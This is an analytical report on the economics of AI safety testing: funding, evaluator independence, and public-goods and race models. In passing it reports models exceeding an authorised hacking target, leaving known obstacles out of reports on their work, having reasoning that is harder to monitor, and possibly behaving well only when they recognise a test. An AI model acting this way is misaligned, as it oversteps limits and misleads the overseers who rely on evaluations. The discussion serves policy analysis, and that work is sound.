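Writers often divide spending on AI by spending on safety to show that society neglects AI safety, but neither number in the example below measures what it needs to. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI investment this year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. The thirtieth-largest economy produces very roughly half a trillion dollars a year, and dividing that by the $100 million above gives a ratio of 5,000 to one.

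Much of the investment pays for data centres, and a data centre that trains models can also answer questions for paying customers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that revenues from the most advanced models grew by more than 400% in a year, so customer demand probably explains much of the construction. It would be odd to count a computer that drafts emails as spending on capability research, especially when the same computer might run safety tests overnight.

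The $100 million excludes what developers spend on testing their own models. That may well be more than all outside testing costs, but developers don't publish their safety budgets. If they spent a combined $900 million a year on safety evaluation (an invented figure), the ratio would fall from 5,000 to 500. The ratio is therefore of little use, because one unpublished number could make it wrong by a factor of ten.

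Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show how much testing is enough, because the cost of a test depends on what the tester needs to find out. If a company doubles the number of chips in its data centres to serve more customers, finding out whether the model could help somebody make a weapon doesn't become twice as expensive. The ratio would get worse even though the testing was just as good.

The ratio is better evidence about affordability. If AI investment runs to hundreds of billions, the industry could pay for ten times the current amount of outside testing with little effect on its total spending, which weakens any claim that companies can't afford more tests. Total investment has no bearing on the welfare question of whether those tests would be worth their cost.

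### Comparing one kind of tester with another

A fairer comparison is between funding for measuring safety and funding for measuring capability. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, is a reasonable counterpart to METR. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. The largest donor, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, gave about $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

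In 2024, METR's income was roughly three times the donations Epoch lists for that year. Epoch may have overtaken METR by late 2026, since its latest grant is larger than METR's reported share of the Audacious award. Both grants could cover several years, so they are hard to convert into annual income. Still, the two groups operate on a broadly similar scale, nowhere near a ratio of 5,000 to one.

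Neither organisation is a pure example of its type. Most of Epoch's grants are for general support, and its staff also track data centres and study the future of AI. The listed donations specifically for benchmarks, where an amount is stated, total only $270,000: $70,000 to improve FrontierMath and $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete. People who worry about loss of control use that result, as do people who want to know which model is better at programming.

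Staff counts show a similar pattern. In September 2025, AISI, METR and Apollo Research together had roughly 100 technical staff, while Epoch had about 25 people in all. These rough estimates leave out the university researchers who build most public benchmarks and the employees who test models inside companies. A complete comparison would require the same private information that the spending ratio lacks.

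On this evidence, donors do not appear to be underfunding safety testers in order to pay for capability benchmarks, though two organisations are a very small sample. Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It developed FrontierMath for OpenAI, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. METR takes no money from AI companies. A group that measures capability can therefore sell to developers while raising donations, whereas a safety tester that wants to stay independent of developers has to give up the richest customers in the market.

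### What large tests cost

Safety tests can also need expensive materials. EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that to build the test responsibly, his team would have to buy information about zero-days on the market where hackers sell them. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

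A test with 50 of these flaws (an invented but modest number) would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $5 million before programming costs, or a quarter to half of CAISI's annual budget. The test might not stay useful for long, because a flaw loses its value as a test question once somebody publishes it. SWE-bench, by contrast, took its raw material from GitHub for free.

Canal's figures are one contractor's estimate for one unusually demanding test, and a bank of multiple-choice questions would cost far less. One developer told him that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities. That would save the tester from buying them, but it could endanger the systems of people who never agreed to take part.

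Testers told Axios that larger benchmarks use more and more computing power and are becoming too expensive to build. Apollo's 2024 estimate that running tests takes about 10% of the effort may therefore be too low for today's longest tests. METR's accounts understate its computing costs because developers give it large amounts of free model use. Free use can be worth more than the recipient's cash funding. According to HM Treasury, the British government is setting up a laboratory to detect biological threats with £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in model credits. None of this counts as evaluation funding, because the laboratory will use AI rather than test it. The credits also presumably cost the companies less than their stated value.

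Salaries may matter more than either. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that fundraising limits how many people METR can recruit, particularly because AI companies' pay has risen so fast. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. A tester's budget can therefore grow without funding more testing if most of the increase goes to matching developers' salaries.

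### What each payer might want

Developers are the obvious customers for outside tests, but this creates a conflict of interest, because a company that pays for a test can choose a friendlier tester next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between industry and auditing jobs. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The contributors include staff from METR, Apollo and Epoch, so the paper partly reflects testers' own view of what could go wrong in their field.

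Epoch accepts fees and tries to manage the conflict of interest with rules. When choosing clients, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything publishable, and it promises to disclose sponsorship and any agreement about access to data. Disclosure lets readers discount a result if the sponsor had an interest in it, but it doesn't stop fees from affecting which questions the tester takes up.

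METR refuses company money but still depends on companies for access to their models. Its founder named free model access as an example of a conflicting incentive. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks that short testing windows and limited access follow from the same problem. Even a developer that has never paid a tester can end the tester's work by withdrawing access to its models, and no donor could replace that access.

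METR was once open to gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. The change makes sense because employees who own shares in a developer may lose money if a tester reports that the developer's model is dangerous.

Other donors could push in the opposite direction. Those who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by alarming results than by reassuring ones, and a tester that relies on them could come to favour tests likely to produce alarm. This is only a possibility, and METR depends less on any one supporter because it has many, from the Pew Charitable Trusts to individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. Epoch has a different financial interest, since it invests part of its funds in semiconductor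 and AI shares and stands to gain when the industry does well.

Government money makes a tester less dependent on developers but more dependent on politicians. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks, and it could presumably survive without that contract. CAISI lacks that protection, and in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally, and critics worried that findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the industry.

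The halt in publication is the clearest case here of a payer affecting what the public learns from tests. There is much less evidence that payers change the findings themselves. METR's founder and Chan describe pressures on testers but no altered results, and the critics of CAISI's new arrangement were expressing a fear. But the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use private information, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

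Comparing testers with different funders would help if they examined the same model with the same methods. The closest comparison available is suggestive but poorly controlled. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered. Politics could explain the difference, but so could AISI's much larger budget and staff.

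## Who gains when a firm pays for a safety test

A safety test can benefit society and still lose money for the firm that builds it, because the firm receives only part of the benefit. Bengio and colleagues report that most AI risk management remains voluntary, so developers mostly decide for themselves whether to pay for tests. Their decision depends on how much of the harm from an unsafe system they would bear and on whether a rival might pay for the test instead.

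### A worked example

Suppose that a test for dangerous biological knowledge costs $5 million and averts $50 million of expected harm (the figures are invented). Expected harm is the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability, so a test that cut the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point would avert $50 million. Five developers can use the test, and the savings fall like this:

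| Who saves | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|
| The developer that builds the test | $2 million |
| Four rivals that reuse it | $8 million ($2 million each) |
| The public | $40 million |
| Total | $50 million |

Society would gain $45 million after paying for the test. The builder would lose $3 million, so it declines.

How much of the harm would the builder have to bear before it paid? If it bears a share s of the harm H that the test averts, and the test costs C, it pays when

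s × H > C, or s > C / H

Here C / H is 5 / 50, so the builder would have to bear at least 10% of the harm to justify paying for the test, but it bears only 4%. If a test averted the same harm for $1 million, the threshold would be 2%, and the builder would pay for it without encouragement. Firms should therefore build cheap tests more readily than expensive ones.

The builder needs another $3 million of private return to get from 4% to 10%. That is 7.5% of the public's $40 million, so a fairly weak liability law could provide it. Suppose instead that the law made each developer pay for all the harm its own model does to the public, and that each of the five models accounts for a fifth of that harm. The builder would then save $10 million by running the test and would be willing to spend $5 million on it. But it would still refuse a $15 million test that averted the same $50 million in losses,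 because the other $40 million in savings would go to its rivals, and liability doesn't make them pay for a test they reuse.

All of this assumes that somebody acts on the result. A test averts nothing if the developer releases the model despite a bad score. If acting on the result means delaying a launch, the lost sales are part of the test's cost. If those lost sales are expected to be $4 million, the share that the developer must bear rises from 10% to 18%.

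### Waiting for a rival to pay

A $5 million test would save the five developers $10 million in total, so it is worth building even if they ignore the benefit to the public. If they split the cost equally, each pays $1 million and saves $2 million. But if four of them pay $1.25 million each, the fifth still saves $2 million, so each would prefer that the others pay. Economists call this free riding, and Blomquist and colleagues expect it from countries and research institutions as well as companies.

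*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a similar problem with the industry's reputation. An AI accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would hurt every developer, including the careful ones. Each developer therefore wants the others to test thoroughly but has little reason to pay for thorough testing itself.

A builder could avoid free riding by keeping the test private and charging for it. In the example it's $3 million short, so it would need $750,000 from each of four rivals, and the test saves each rival $2 million. The obstacle is trust, because a rival would have to rely on a competitor's test and perhaps let the competitor examine an unreleased model. An independent tester could sell to all five developers, but depending on their fees would give it a conflict of interest. Developers can also pool their money, as they did on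 a small scale for the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

Free riding matters less when one firm is much bigger than the rest. Suppose the builder saved $6 million and its four rivals $1 million each. The industry's total would still be $10 million, but the builder would now pay for the test alone and let the others use it. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when one member gains enough to provide a public good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states. If a government's citizens stood to suffer a quarter of the public's harm, paying for the test would save them $10 million, twice what it cost. This may partly explain why Britain pays for so much of the world's outside testing, although Blomquist and colleagues warn that powerful states acting alone can also make an AI race worse.

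Firms can also free ride on a rival's customers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each choose between releasing an AI product now and waiting. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which gives an imperfect signal of whether its product is safe. If its rival releases, everyone learns whether the rival's product is safe, and because the two products use similar technology, the firm that waited learns something about its own. When beta tests are poor, each firm may wait, hoping the other will release first. Sometimes fewer firms then release early than would maximise their joint profit.

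### The cap that bankruptcy puts on losses

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose the law makes a builder liable for all the harm its model causes, and a test lowers the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by one in 10,000. The test averts $50 million of expected harm. But if the company is worth $20 billion, that is the most it can lose, so the test reduces its expected loss by only $2 million. A $5 million test therefore costs the company more than it saves, even under full liability. The test would pay for itself only if the company were worth more than $50 billion.

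Even if the damage were $5 trillion, which would raise the social return to $500 million, the private return would still be $2 million. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof. Trout adds that a firm that expects a government bailout has a similar cap on its losses. Overconfidence can shrink the private return further, and Trout thinks it is common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. Founders who believe an accident is half as likely as it is will value the test at $1 million instead of $2 million.

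The cap hardly affects tests for small, frequent failures, because any established firm can afford the damages. Trout argues that markets also help to discipline firms over small risks and accidents involving their own products, but do so much less for catastrophes that hit bystanders. The private return should therefore fall furthest short of the social return for dangerous-capability evaluations. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance and argues for a form of compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic holds regardless. The cap matters less for the biggest developers. Alphabet, which owns Google, could survive damages that would bankrupt a start-up.

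### Why firms pay for capability benchmarks anyway

Spillovers can't fully explain why safety evaluations are undersupplied, because published capability benchmarks are also public goods and firms still pay for them. OpenAI, for example, commissioned FrontierMath.

Suppose a coding benchmark costs $5 million and brings $50 million of benefits, including $8 million of extra profit for its sponsor, whose model does well on it (again, the figures are invented). The spillover to other people is $42 million, nearly as much as the $48 million in the safety example, but the sponsor gains $3 million after costs and so pays for the benchmark. The size of the spillover measures how much society loses if nobody builds a test, while a firm's decision to build one depends on its private return.

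Capability tests are better supplied than safety tests partly because they bring their sponsors and users private gains that safety tests lack. A developer can win customers by reporting a score on somebody else's benchmark, and developers' demand for such scores gives outsiders a reason to build more benchmarks. But a good result on a test for weapons knowledge wins few customers, and a bad one may delay a launch.

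The definition of a public good doesn't guarantee that a firm gains more from a capability benchmark than from a safety test, and there are exceptions. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a developer can profit from a test of factual accuracy, while a capability benchmark for an obscure trade may bring its sponsor nothing. If private gains explain the shortage of safety tests, it should be worst for tests of harm to people who aren't customers and fairly mild for tests of faults that customers notice.

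A sponsor can even gain more from a capability benchmark than society does. If most of that $8 million comes from customers who would otherwise have bought a rival's equally good model, the sponsor gains mostly by taking sales from the rival. Firms may then pay for more capability benchmarks than society needs, and part of the gap between the two kinds of test would reflect an oversupply of benchmarks.

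Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two similar forces in a model of how fast developers work. Three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The first force is shared danger, because a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, but each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second is competition for a commercial prize that is more likely to go to whoever arrives first. In Gan's main scenario, the three get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest.

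Gan then removes the two forces one after the other. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. The contest's share of the gap depends on which force is removed first, and it averages 65% across the two orders. That average falls to 44% if full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, rather than the 75% in the main scenario.

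These percentages would suggest that the commercial prize matters about as much as the spillover, or more, but they depend on a strength of contest that Gan chose rather than measured. He set it at the level that would make the laboratories devote half their computing power to research, so the contest accounts for all the speed that the other forces can't. He also holds safety effort fixed, so the model can't show how much testing a firm would buy. The model is a reason to take the second premise seriously, but the size of the effect for tests remains unknown.

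### When customers bear the cost of accidents

In the worked example, the public simply suffers harm. But many users of AI models are businesses, which lose money when a model misbehaves and can pay to prevent it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer sells access to its model to several competing businesses. These could be, for example, travel agencies that use the model to run their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, it damages the agency's reputation.

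The developer moves first and decides how much safety data to collect for training. It then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally how much to sell. Tsoy assumes that only the agencies bear the cost of accidents. The developer benefits from safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. An agency's cost per sale is

cost = a + b / N^β

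where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, β measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty, and N is the effective amount of safety data. N is the agency's own data, k, plus a discounted amount of the developer's data, n^ρ, with ρ between zero and one. The discount reflects the fact that an agency can collect data better suited to its own work.

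Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it takes sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from zero to one), a given cut in one agency's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry, according to the formulas.

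In the same case, the agencies invest more than the industry would like, but slightly less than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which adds consumers' gains as buyers to the industry's profits. Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the best level of safety investment for society could be higher still.

The developer, by contrast, may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and gets half of what each agency gains, and that ρ is one half, so the value of additional data to the agencies falls fairly quickly as it collects more. Under Tsoy's formulas, it would collect about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, if the agencies are also investing.

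The chatbots may be no less safe as a result. As long as the agencies add data of their own, they make up the whole shortfall and N stays the same. The industry does lose money, because every agency pays for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. If the developer has enough customers, its return can grow so much that it does all the work and the agencies do none.

Tsoy's "investment" means data for safety training, so applying the results to tests takes care. An agency has a good reason to test its own chatbot for bad legal advice, but no obvious reason to publish the test. Ten agencies might each pay to discover a flaw that the developer could have found before selling them the model. There would be plenty of testing, but too few shared tests before the model reaches the agencies. The waste could be worse for tests than for data. Tsoy assumes that costs rise in proportion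 to the amount of data, whereas most of the cost of a test comes from building it, so a small agency might not test at all.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency loses no bookings when a stranger uses the same underlying AI model to plan an attack, so it won't pay a higher fee to prevent one. The main version of Tsoy's model also has only one developer, so no rivals can reuse its work. Tsoy's results are therefore a reason to expect decent private incentives to test for everyday errors, but they don't weaken the case that dangerous-capability evaluations are undersupplied.

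Tsoy also works out what regulation would do:

- A minimum safety standard for the agencies' products changes nothing if it is below what the agencies would choose anyway. A higher standard raises total investment, and the developer never responds by investing less.
- A minimum standard for the developer never lowers total investment. If it is moderate, the agencies cut their own spending by just enough to leave the total where it was, and the benefit comes from less duplication.
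- Fines for accidents raise investment but reduce profits.
- Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but somebody has to fund them. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the industry could cover part of a subsidy to the developer.

Very strict standards could lead agencies to stop using the model or the developer to leave the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in an earlier model that weak regulation could reduce safety investment. Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes the difference to their simpler account of costs and the absence of direct competition and bargaining.

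These results depend on Tsoy's assumption that regulators can enforce a standard perfectly through a well-designed audit at a fixed cost. An audit that measured how often an AI model causes accidents would be a safety evaluation, and somebody would have to build it. Tsoy's model can show what a standard would achieve once a good test exists, but not whether anyone would pay for the test.

### When developers race

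*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) covers the catastrophic risks that Tsoy leaves out. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. A disaster hits every firm, whichever one causes it.

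They find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed and the risk of disaster rises. They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but keep racing above that size even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value.

A firm can't escape a disaster caused by its rivals' race by staying out, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Dziuda explains this reasoning in a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Suppose a firm would lose $100 billion in a disaster, and its rivals' race has a 30% chance of causing one (the numbers are invented). If the firm stays out, its expected loss is $30 billion. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 32%, but the firm gets a 20% chance of a $20 billion prize. Its expected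 loss falls to $28 billion, so it joins. Every firm can reason this way, but all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

Testing isn't a separate choice in this model, but it uses staff, time and computing power that could go towards speed, so we expect more rivals to mean less testing. The problem is harder above the critical size, where firms already know that the race is a bad bet and race anyway. A test that confirmed the danger would not change their decision. If the model is right about such a market, paying for more tests would not reduce the risk unless someone outside the firms, such as a regulator, acted on the results.

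Tests could still help firms make believable promises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms can benefit from committing to slower, safer development, because rivals respond by slowing down too. Such a promise works only if rivals believe it, and an outside evaluation is one way to check that a firm is keeping it. In Gan's model, however, when one laboratory slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

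In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI. In a small market it can also lower the risk, because firms can spend more on safety. Once the market passes the critical size, more resources raise the risk instead. Free computing power or a general grant could therefore make a race among many firms more dangerous. A funder who wants more safety tests would do better to pay for them directly.

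### When private incentives are enough

A developer can make the right decision about releasing a product while bearing only part of the harm, because it receives only part of the benefit. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist will release its product at the best time for society if the share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the total benefit to itself and consumers. Suppose a safe product would bring its maker $1 billion and consumers $4 billion, while an unsafe one would do $10 billion of damage. The firm receives a fifth of the benefit, so it should pay for a fifth of the damage, or $2 billion. If it had to pay the full $10 billion, it would wait too long to release the product.

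In the model of Choi and colleagues, competition upsets this balance because a beta test delays release, and a firm that stops to test may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Both firms may release untested products even when the test would be perfectly accurate, so better tests alone can't fix the problem. But if the product is so likely to be unsafe that neither firm releases early, competition does no damage.

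*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the speed of development. In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high they restrain themselves without any regulation, purely to protect their profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

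We can work out roughly where restraint starts to pay. Two evenly matched firms both prefer keeping pace with safety to racing forever when

effective risk of disaster > (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety advances at half their top speed, profit-seeking firms would prefer to slow down together only once the risk of disaster passed 10% a year, which is an alarmingly high threshold. Faster safety progress lowers the threshold. Even when both firms would prefer to slow down together, they may not do so, since each might still gain by breaking away.

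*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes a darker view. 

This 2025 paper models the race to AGI as a contest in which coming second is very damaging and a disaster would hurt every player. If a player would suffer the same loss whoever moves first, that loss cancels out when the player compares moving with waiting, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster does not restrain the race. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one firm's restraint reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm lowers the risk by pausing. If a rival would cause the same disaster instead, pausing gains the firm nothing.

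Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This suggests that each firm has a private reason to want its rival tested, since an outside evaluation of unreleased models would reveal such a lead sooner. Evidence of high risk might also persuade firms to slow down, but reassuring evidence might lead them to race.

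Developers do pay for some tests of harms that would fall mostly on the public. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Concern for reputation, the prospect of regulation or the convictions of staff may have raised the companies' private return on testing, or the companies may not have been thinking only of profit. This does not mean that they test as much as society would want. A developer that bears 4% of the harm, as in the worked example, will pay for any test that averts harm worth more than 25 times its cost, but will turn down one that averts harm worth ten times its cost.

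## What a capability score earns its developer

A developer can use a good capability score to attract customers and investors, and use the underlying test to train its next model. The last section's worked example assumed that a coding benchmark would bring its sponsor $8 million of extra profit. Real developers behave as though scores are worth at least that much, but the evidence that scores raise sales is mostly correlational. Better models tend to have both higher scores and more customers, so it's hard to tell how many customers came because of the scores.

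### What buyers see at a launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has nine tables of results with 40 rows in total. Each row is a test, and the columns are Astra, an earlier OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol, three models from Anthropic and one from Google.

| What the rows test | Rows | Rows with a rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work, such as coding, mathematics and office tasks | 29 | 23 |
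| Cybersecurity | 5 | 3 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend) | 6 | 1 |

The cybersecurity tests mostly measure skills that an attacker would need, so they could count as capability tests or safety tests. Even if we count all five as safety tests, the tests of useful work outnumber the safety tests by 29 to 11. The gap is larger among tests that let readers compare Astra with a rival, which include 23 of the 29 tests of useful work but only one of the six alignment tests. OpenAI labels four of those six "internal", so outsiders probably can't supply the missing scores.

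OpenAI's post includes comparisons that Astra loses. Of the 23 tests of useful work with a rival's score, Astra leads on 17, ties on one and trails an Anthropic model on five. The post also covers safety. Its first sentence calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and an early paragraph describes a test in which models faced a very hard or impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But the five charts directly under the introduction are all about capability, and the alignment table leaves out the unwelcome finding that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI reports this in the text, without a figure, and refers readers to the system card for details.

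The first ten sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover topics such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and dangerous capabilities, and none is about coding, mathematics or office work. The sections on alignment and on monitoring the model's reasoning take up about 50 pages. OpenAI did plenty of safety testing for Astra, but it put most of the results in a long technical document that few buyers are likely to read.

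Two launch announcements in November each had a single section on safety and alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has eight sections, and its opening paragraphs describe how the models helped engineers with software migrations, solved two problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has seven sections.

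OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again goes into much more detail, with separate assessments of biological, chemical and cyber risks and of whether the models could speed up AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, picks out several setbacks OpenAI reports there. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and OpenAI changed what they refuse after finding them less resistant to jailbreaks. Three launches by two companies are a small sample, but the AI Index tables show a similar imbalance across seven models.

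Journalists tend to repeat the figures developers supply. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on four capability benchmarks, all alongside rivals' scores. On alignment, it gives no numbers, only Anthropic's statement that the new models matched or beat recent ones on most measures. Likewise, the key points in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* cover benchmarks, price and the model's ability to check its own work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) raises the question of how safely anyone could deploy Astra, but OpenAI's tables had only one row that a reporter could have used to rank models by safety.

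### From a score to a sale

Some buyers start with a ranking. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an index, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model first out of 74, with a score of 65. A high rank doesn't last long, though. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company marks that model as superseded and suggests considering GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 11 weeks later.

When Anthropic filed to go public, it disclosed that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A developer that stopped releasing competitive models could lose its customers quickly. But the figure doesn't show that benchmark scores sold the new models, because many existing customers presumably switched to the latest version and might have done so without seeing any scores.

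Surveys of buyers have the same weakness. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a survey of 495 American business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The survey put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40% in November 2025, up from 12% in 2023, and its share of spending on coding at 54%. Anthropic's models were often at or near the top of coding benchmarks during those years, so the trend is consistent with scores bringing in customers, but it is equally consistent with programmers trying the models and liking them.

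One commentator explains a slowdown in Anthropic's growth partly by causes other than benchmark scores. The company's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, after growing by 145% in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when the models' practical quality was weaker relative to rivals, and also mentions customers' dislike of some versions and problems with data retention.

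Large customers also run their own tests. In the Astra launch post, a manager at the trading firm Jane Street praises the model's results on the firm's internal coding benchmarks, and an executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, does the same for his company's testing benchmark. Companies may therefore use public scores to choose which models to try, then use private tests to choose which one to buy. That would make public scores most valuable to developers that buyers might otherwise overlook.

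The link with investors is easier to document because analysts explain their reasoning. PitchBook (2026), which supplies data on private companies, gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its "moat", meaning its ability to hold off competitors. It cited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. So at least one analyst used a capability score to assess a developer's prospects, though this doesn't show whether investors then paid more for the shares. A reputation for having the best model presumably also helps a developer recruit researchers, though pay may matter more.

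Even a tiny effect on sales could justify the cost of a benchmark. One per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $168 million. At the 11% adjusted operating margin that thezvi reports, that would be about $18 million of profit, more than three times the cost of the $5 million benchmark in the worked example. This calculation doesn't show how many sales a score brings, but a developer that isn't sure whether scores matter still has good reason to pay for them.

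### Benchmarks as practice material

A capability test helps a model's developer before anyone else sees the score. Engineers can train a model in two ways, test both versions on the same tasks and keep the method that did better. If a program can check the answers, they can also train the model on similar tasks with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely.

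Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a software bug, and two of them pass the project's tests. If a success is worth one point and a failure nothing, the average is 0.25. A common training method subtracts this average from each score, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that their models solve only some of the time. The same tasks separate good models from better ones in a benchmark.

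Whoever pays for a benchmark like SWE-bench gets a score to advertise and a method for making training data. SWE-bench combines a reported bug, a real project and a set of tests, and the same method works for a huge number of other projects on GitHub. Training on the benchmark's own questions would make its scores meaningless, but a developer can train on problems from these other projects instead.

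Some safety tests offer the same second return. A program can check whether a model attacked a computer without permission, so developers could use such tasks to train models to stay within limits. But the model may learn to recognise the test and behave well only there. Tests of knowledge about biological weapons mostly lack this second return, because no responsible developer wants to train its product to score higher on them. A developer could use the questions to train the model to refuse, but that would improve a safeguard few customers asked for.

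### Who pays for capability benchmarks

Capability benchmarks have a wide range of sponsors. Universities build many of them, and donors support non-profits such as Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation. Companies that sell products built on AI models have started making their own. OpenAI reported GPT-6.2's results on Cognition's FrontierCode and on a legal test named after Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Such companies can recover some of the cost by using the results to choose better models for their products. In 2025, investors also put $100 million into Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which began as a university project.

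Developers pay for internal tests, and sometimes they pay outsiders. In the best-known case, OpenAI commissioned 300 difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI for the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions, but the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of about 25% for o3, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know OpenAI was involved.

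Critics objected to the secrecy and to the possibility that OpenAI had trained its model on the answers. Epoch apologised in January 2025 for not being more open. It said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to use the problems for training, and was preparing a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. A verbal promise is weak protection when a launch depends on the score, and outsiders couldn't check it.

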